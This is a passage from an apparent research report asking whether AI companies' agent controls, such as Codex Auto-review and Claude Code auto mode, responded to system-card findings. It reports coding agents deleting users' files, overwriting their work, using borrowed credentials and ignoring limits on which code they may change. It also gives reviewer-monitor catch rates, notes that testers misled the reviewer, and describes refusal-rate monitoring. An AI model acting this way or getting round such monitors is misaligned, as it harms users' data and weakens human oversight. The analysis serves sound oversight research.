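A ChatGPT safety control is a similar example. In September 2025, users complained of "silent overrides" when the product moved their messages to a different model (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had begun testing a safety system that could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. He added that the company had mentioned such switching before (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

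According to The Decoder, OpenAI had described the system earlier that month as a safeguard for "acute distress". Turley's description covered many more conversations. A researcher who had only the earlier post would have known that the control existed but underestimated how often it applied. They might have treated a switch in a mildly emotional conversation as evidence of a different control.

### Incidents that no system card reports

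A system card can't include an incident that happens after it is published. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in June and engineers add a rule in response the next week. The only explanation may be in an internal incident review, which the company might keep private to protect the customer or to avoid describing a weakness it hasn't fixed. To an outside reader, the rule could look like a slow response to a similar finding in a system card from February.

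Companies sometimes disclose such causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after incidents its evaluations had missed, then restored limited access with added monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra's abilities had "added urgency" to work on its safeguards. That wording better supports the claim that these developments sped up the work than the claim that they prompted it, because the company could add urgency only to work it had already begun or planned.

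An unreported incident is hard to rule out as a rival explanation because it can match a system-card finding in both timing and content. The same model may make the same mistake in testing and in a customer's project, so a rule that fits the card may fit the incident equally well. The internal log behind auto mode shows that a company can hold a set of cases alongside those in its system card. Researchers should therefore include an unreported incident among the rival explanations from the start, even if they don't know what it was.

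Sometimes the details of a control suggest what to look for. In version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, the rule against reading the host machine's credentials came with others, including one against connecting to neighbouring containers (isolated environments on the same machine) that the agent didn't start. All of them concern an agent reaching beyond the environment it was given. Anthropic lists the rules without giving a reason. A group this closely related could have followed an incident at Anthropic, news of the Hugging Face breach or a planned security review. The Opus 4.6 card's example of a borrowed GitHub token matches only the credentials rule.

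### Which causes companies choose to announce

Companies choose which causes to make public, and crediting a test makes them look better than admitting that a customer lost data. The links they announce will therefore tend to overrepresent their successful tests.

Uneven disclosure can greatly distort the public record. Suppose a company builds 100 controls, 40 because of its tests and 60 because of incidents. It announces the cause of half the controls that came from tests and a tenth of those that came from incidents, which makes 20 announcements about tests and 6 about incidents. Even if every announcement is true, tests account for 77% of the announced causes but only 40% of the actual ones.

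The bias matters most when a researcher wants to know how often findings lead to controls, because counting announcements would give the wrong answer. A better method is to list every change to an agent's permissions during a fixed period, then report how many have a stated cause and how many are unexplained. This keeps changes without a stated cause in the results, though it can't reveal what caused them.

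Companies also publish unflattering explanations, but often after outsiders already know about the problem. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code changes followed weeks of complaints, and Turley's statement responded to what he called "strong reactions". If an agent exceeded its instructions in one customer's private repository, the company would face much less pressure to explain what it changed.

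A company's account of its own history can be selective too. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in its post about safety and alignment. The post presented progress in AI as continuous and emphasised the value of learning from gradual releases. Brundage argued that it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Because OpenAI had a current policy to defend and Brundage had his own views on it, documents from the time would be better evidence than either account.

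### Repeating a test on the live product

A researcher who can't see a company's settings can still measure their effects by giving the product the same task on many dates. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* to track when language models refused requests. Their system, AI Watchman, asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. It used a fixed revision of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

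AI Watchman repeated the model tests every two weeks and counted a response as a refusal if it contained an error code or a listed phrase, such as "I can't repeat". It also sent the pages to OpenAI's separate moderation system every week. In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often, so in this case the test confirmed a documented change.

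The test also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation system showed no similar increase, so a fault in the Wikipedia texts is an unlikely explanation. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards.

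Language models can answer the same request differently by chance, so Dai and colleagues repeated four of the requests 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Outright refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 |
| "Abortion" | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (an unrelated comparison) | 0 |

The model hadn't refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests. If it refused a page 75% of the time on each of two dates, one attempt per date would still give different results 37.5% of the time. The repeated tests show that refusals on abortion had become common, but there was no equivalent set of 100 attempts from August for comparison. Dai and colleagues concluded only that such refusals had "likely" increased.

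The researchers couldn't establish what caused their results. Abortion medication was in the news because Texas legislators passed a bill on it on September 3, but OpenAI had announced no policy change, and the researchers accept that chance or an unrelated update could explain the results. Each round also took about ten days, which limited how precisely they could date a change.

A researcher could test an agent's controls the same way, by asking Claude Code to tidy a disposable repository and recording whether the agent proposes an unauthorised deletion and whether auto mode blocks it. Recording both would help distinguish a change in the model from a change in the control. Detecting a small change would still take many attempts. A researcher would need about 200 proposed deletions on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual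 5% significance level.

Cost is another limit. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly tests for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in model fees, and that repeating the tests enough to measure random variation could multiply this by 100. They reduced the cost by using direct developer access to the models. That method could miss the relevant change in Claude Code, since Anthropic said that the three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints didn't affect its developer interface.

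### What else can fill the gap?

Published packages can reveal changes that release notes leave out. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, an outside tracker, summarised differences between packages from June to September 2026. Its entry for version 2.1.200 mentions refinements to "security and exfiltration policies", which fits Anthropic's later documentation of a new rule about public repositories in that version. Other entries list new feature flags or work on the auto mode classifier, but not Anthropic's reasons for the changes.

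Such summaries can't replace the packages. The visible part of the entry for version 2.1.257 doesn't mention the rules about credentials and containers. The tracker also lists one comparison backwards, from version 2.1.243 to 2.1.241. A change's absence from a summary is therefore weak evidence that the package didn't contain it.

Staff statements can supply a reason within days, as Cherny's did, but a short public reply may give only part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny attributed the lower reasoning effort to complaints about token use, meaning the amount of text the model processed and produced. In its later account, Anthropic emphasised delays long enough to make the program appear frozen, and mentioned token use as an additional problem. The two explanations are compatible, but a researcher who had only Cherny's would have missed the delays. Staff can also edit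 or delete posts, so it's worth saving a copy.

Researchers can ask the company directly, preferably with a question that has a short factual answer. "Did work on this check begin before February 5?" is easier to answer and to compare with other records than a general question about motives. Researchers can infer little from a refusal because companies often decline to discuss internal decisions. Anthropic declined to comment on the record when Fortune asked about the complaints, then published its detailed account nine days after the article appeared.

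Regulators and courts can sometimes compel a company to produce proposals, messages and incident reviews. But legal requests cover only the matters in dispute, can take years, and may produce documents that the public never sees. The parties may also quote selectively from what they receive. If a court obtained every surviving proposal for a control and none mentioned the system-card finding, that would be strong evidence against a claim that the finding led to the control, unless the people who made the decision never wrote down their reasons.

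## Can a link be tested when the company cites no finding?

When a company never explains why it built a control, a researcher can still look for a pattern across many findings and controls. If findings lead to controls, relevant changes should be more common soon after a system card is published than at other times. This test requires a long series of comparable findings.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes fairly close to being a case where such a link can be tested. OpenAI has repeated the same evaluation of destructive behaviour in a series of system cards, and it publishes Codex's code. In late April 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched auto mode, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex but did not link Auto-review to a finding in any card.

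### Scores and controls since 2025

The test measures how well a coding model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI introduced it in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The card also included scores for two older models, 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5-Codex had launched in September, so its score became public about two months later.

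| Date of card | Model | Score (higher is better) | Controls around that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | sandbox on by default on Mac and Linux, experimental on Windows |
| December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Windows sandbox no longer described as experimental |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | new instructions to ask users about conflicting edits |
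| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | rules for confirmations in computer use become adjustable |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | Auto-review released at about the same time |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | extra cautionary instructions dropped |

The main sandbox defaults stayed the same while the scores changed. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported that Codex already ran in a sandbox without network access when GPT-5-Codex launched. OpenAI described its limits on network access and file edits in the same words from November to February. These limits could do little to raise the score, because a user's edits are usually inside the project, where the agent may change files freely.

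The scores also don't isolate the model's own tendencies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to protect users' data, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. February's rise to 0.88 may therefore be partly due to the instructions OpenAI added to Codex at the time. If so, the score partly measures a product control, and a researcher can't treat it as a finding that came before the control.

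The July drop is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no number of test cases beside these scores. If each model had been tested on 100 cases, a gap as large as the one between 0.88 and 0.83 would appear by chance about three times in ten. When OpenAI counted only cases in which the model also completed the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 0.44.

Two measures can give opposite results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which models had to undo their own changes after a long task without damaging the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex had done better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the original test, but it scored lower for preserving the user's work on the new one, at 0.08 compared with 0.18. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53. Someone who hadn't chosen a measure beforehand could describe GPT-5.3-Codex as either an improvement or a setback.

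OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Those tests differ from the coding test, so the result doesn't extend the series in the table.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is the system card closest in time to Auto-review. According to eido-askayo (2026), a blogger who summarised the card, OpenAI estimated from internal coding traffic that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and nearly all of the difference was low severity. The model sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. If any system-card finding led to Auto-review, this one is a natural candidate.

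### What OpenAI has said about Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explained the feature on April 30 and said OpenAI had released it "last week", which suggests a release between April 20 and 26.

Until then, Codex users could either answer frequent permission prompts or choose Full Access, which removes both the prompts and the sandbox. With Auto-review, the agent stays in the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without granting new permissions. However, some decisions do pass from people to a model. In a March 11 copy of the documentation, OpenAI wrote that calls to outside apps always needed approval if the app had labelled them destructive. These requests now go to the reviewer agent when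 Auto-review is on.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| went to the reviewer, which denied them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| went to the reviewer, which denied them, and Codex stopped for the user | 3 |

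The user was interrupted three times, compared with 720 under manual approval. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, in line with the claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99%. Both figures measure convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

OpenAI measured the approval rate more formally on a sample of requests from March 2026 that its staff had approved. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% count as false alarms only if the staff were right to approve them, and some staff may have approved requests out of habit.

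For safety, OpenAI mostly used invented cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions:

| Test | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|
| overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| the same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
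| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

The 90.3% isn't comparable to the 83% of overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic used real actions. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers had misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims.

Their main reason for building it is that frequent permission prompts weaken security. Frustrated users switch to Full Access, write rules that approve too much, or approve commands they don't understand. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Their other reason is that prompts reduce productivity, since long tasks stop while an agent waits for permission. They cite no system card and describe no incident in which a model overstepped.

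The findings in the cards also match the control poorly. The destructive-action test concerns a model overwriting a user's work inside the project, and ignoring a limit on code changes is also mostly a problem inside the project. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss most of this behaviour. A company responding mainly to these findings would probably have built a control that checks edits within the project.

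The choice of reviewer model also counts slightly against a link to the GPT-5.5 finding. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, although more powerful models had done better in OpenAI's tests and GPT-5.5 had just come out. The team probably built and tested Auto-review before GPT-5.5 was ready, though it might have preferred the older model for its cost or speed.

The overeagerness test is the best sign that worries about the model's conduct influenced the design, since neither convenience nor defence against attackers would require such a test. But its cases were synthetic, so they don't link the design to a particular observation.

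### How often a change would follow by chance

The timing of Auto-review adds little to this. If permission-related changes arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per week, the chance of at least one in *t* weeks is:

**1 − e^(−*rt*)**

At one change a week, the chance of at least one in the 14 days after any card is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

Codex's actual rate seems to be at least that high. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's official notes, lists 13 updates between October 28 and November 18, 2026. A strict rule counts an update if its highlights describe a change to what the agent may do, or a fix that keeps its permissions and restrictions in force. A broad rule also counts changes to how approval requests appear.

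| Rule | Updates that count | Rate per week | Chance of at least one in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 (versions 0.166.0, 0.169.0 and 0.170.0) | 0.95 | 85% |
| Broad | 5 (also 0.167.0 and 0.168.0) | 1.6 | 96% |

Software releases aren't really independent, because a fix often follows a faulty update within days. A direct count doesn't assume independence. Nine overlapping 14-day windows fit inside the 22 days. Eight contain a change under the strict rule, and all nine do under the broad one.

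Three weeks in autumn can't establish the rate in April, so a proper study would count changes over the whole period the cards cover. It would also have to use the full list of changes for each version, because the highlights leave some out. For version 0.170.0, they omit three changes to a reviewer called Guardian. These are almost certainly changes to Auto-review, because OpenAI keeps Auto-review's default policy in a folder named "guardian".

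Coincidence is also likely for a single control with a fixed date. The six cards in the table span 233 days, from November 18 to July 9. The 14-day windows after the first five cover 70 of those days, so a control released on a random day in that span would have a 30% chance of falling within one. With 30-day windows, the chance would be 64%.

### A match with another cause

OpenAI's response to file deletions in July 2026 shows how a timing test can mislead. In the July 9 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, though absolute rates remained low. In a July 16 post, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirming a handful of reports that the model had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often in Full Access mode without Auto-review, when the model tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the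 user's home directory.

The new safeguards OpenAI promised came within 14 days of the card and concerned destructive actions, so a simple timing test would count them as a match. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connected the deletions to the behaviour described in the card, but also reported that two developers had complained publicly before OpenAI responded. OpenAI knew of the general tendency when it released the model but did not announce these measures then. The finding alone therefore probably did not prompt them, although it may have helped OpenAI recognise the problem quickly.

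The date of the finding is also uncertain. OpenAI had promised in a preview version of the card to update it for the general release, so readers could have seen the finding before July 9.

The reports also disagree about one measure. Techzine wrote that OpenAI was updating the developer message, which contains instructions for the model, while The Decoder reported an update to the developer documentation, which is for people. If Techzine was right, OpenAI was revising the model's instructions a week after it published a statement that GPT-5.6 no longer relied on extra cautionary instructions. Captures of both texts from before and after July 16 could show which one changed.

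### Designing a stronger test

The first step is to choose the period and the cards, and to write a rule for what counts as a relevant change. Two people then code every release note separately, without seeing the card dates. Coders who know that a card came out on Thursday may be more inclined to see a response in Friday's release.

Some entries will be difficult to classify. After an October 31 update, the Codex app asked users who reopened it after a crash whether to resume an interrupted task or keep it paused. By November 10, it resumed eligible tasks automatically. One coder might classify this change as a reliability improvement and another as the loss of an approval step. The rule should specify the correct classification before anyone compares the changes with the system cards.

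Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each coder marks 20 of 100 entries as relevant and they agree on 90 entries overall. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, of the entries. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. This level of agreement is usable, but the ten disagreements could change the result when only a few changes are relevant.

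Next, the researcher compares the windows after cards with windows after placebo dates, which are dates in the same period when the company published no card. In this example, again with invented numbers, a company published eight cards and the researcher drew 200 placebo dates.

| What counts as a match | Placebo dates followed by a match | Cards followed by a match | Chance of at least that many matches without a link |
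|---|---|---|---|
| any change to permissions | 170 of 200 (85%) | 8 of 8 | 27% |
| a change to how the agent handles deletions | 20 of 200 (10%) | 3 of 8 | 4% |

The first 27% is the chance of eight matches in eight tries when each has an 85% chance (0.85 to the eighth power). The 4% is the chance of three or more matches in eight tries when each has a 10% chance. Three specific matches are therefore stronger evidence than eight loose ones. The calculation assumes that the windows are independent and that the researcher chose the definition in advance.

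Placebo dates have a serious weakness, because cards appear with new models and companies often save product changes for those launches. A third step is to count changes the finding shouldn't affect, such as those to voice features or the appearance of the terminal. Suppose deletion-related changes double after cards are published, from 0.5 to 1 per fortnight. If unrelated changes also double, from 4 to 8, launches probably explain both increases. If unrelated changes stay at 4, the finding becomes a more plausible explanation.

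Controls with no adverse finding behind them are also useful to record. Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a fixed policy into the model for when a computer-use agent must ask for confirmation. It then began supplying the policy as text that OpenAI and developers could change. Earlier models had already scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the confirmation tests, and OpenAI's stated reason for the change was flexibility. A study that recorded only changes following bad results would miss this one and underestimate how often controls change anyway.

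The last step is to compare products whose cards report different problems. In system cards dated February 5, 2026, Anthropic reported an agent using another person's credentials, and OpenAI reported models overwriting users' edits. If findings determine controls, the two products should have changed in different ways. OpenAI's added instructions about conflicting edits fit this. But by the end of April, both companies had an automatic reviewer meant to stop data leaks, searches for credentials and destructive actions. The controls were more alike than the findings, which suggests imitation or a shared cause such as approval fatigue.

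The two products also started with different levels of restriction. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi thought it odd that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code. The same finding could lead to a new check in the looser product and no change in the stricter one, so a researcher should measure each product's changes against its own baseline.

### Too few cards and too many releases

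Codex's record is too short for most of these comparisons. In the placebo example, some change to permissions followed 85% of ordinary dates. At that rate, even if a change followed every card, it would take 19 cards for the probability of this happening by chance to fall below 5%. OpenAI published the six cards in the table about 47 days apart on average, so publishing 19 at that pace would take more than two years. Narrower definitions of a change require fewer cards, but they also produce fewer matches to study.

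Pooling products would supply more system cards, but companies run different tests and sometimes change them. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI told developers in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it would regularly update the version of GPT-5-Codex they were using. A score from launch day may not describe the model users had when a control appeared.

Auto-review and GPT-5.5 were released too close together for their release dates to show whether a finding in the GPT-5.5 system card led to Auto-review. OpenAI must have analysed GPT-5.5's behaviour before publishing the card, while Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on traffic from March. Establishing the order would require knowing when each project began, and OpenAI hasn't published those dates.

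### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Auto mode came out on March 24, between 27 and 33 days before Auto-review. OpenAI could have built Auto-review in response, or hurried to finish it if work had already begun. Trębacz and colleagues don't mention auto mode, but companies rarely credit a competitor.

A month would be a short time for OpenAI to build the test sets, run attacks by people and models, try the feature on staff and release it. By April 30, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI, so an earlier start seems more likely. OpenAI might also have heard of Anthropic's plans early, since Ullah's news item about auto mode probably appeared before March 12.

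The designs offer some evidence too. Both features stop after three denials in a row, but three is an obvious number to choose. They differ in what the reviewer can see, which is a less obvious choice. OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's tool results and its messages to the user, while Anthropic hides both from its classifier. Codex also relies on the sandbox to contain ordinary commands, while Claude Code sends many of them to the classifier. If OpenAI copied anything, it was probably the general idea or the timing of the launch, not the details.

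The public repository could provide a better test of this than the announcements. A researcher should search its history for "guardian" as well as "Auto-review", because engineers may have used "guardian" first. If the earliest working version predates any public sign of auto mode, imitation can't explain why OpenAI started building the feature, though it could still explain when OpenAI released it.

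Imitation also undermines the comparison between products. Suppose Anthropic's finding led to auto mode and OpenAI then copied it. Both products would gain a similar control, so the finding would appear to have had no effect even though it led to both. A researcher could reduce this problem by looking only at the period before the competitor could have responded, but for auto mode and Auto-review that period is about a month.

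### Grading the Codex links

On the five-grade scale, the evidence supports these grades:

| Possible cause | Control | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| destructive-action scores in the cards | decision to build Auto-review | 1 |
| GPT-5.5's overeager behaviour | decision to build Auto-review | no grade |
| users avoiding or misunderstanding prompts | decision to build Auto-review | 3 |
| tendency reported in the GPT-5.6 card | safeguards promised in July 2026 | 1 |
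| users' reports of deleted files | safeguards promised in July 2026 | 3 |

The GPT-5.5 finding gets no grade because the records don't show that OpenAI knew of the behaviour before it began work on Auto-review. Comparing the date of an internal test of GPT-5.5 with the date of the first Guardian commit could show which came first. Even if the finding came first, it would get only grade 1, because most of the behaviour it describes takes place inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check it.
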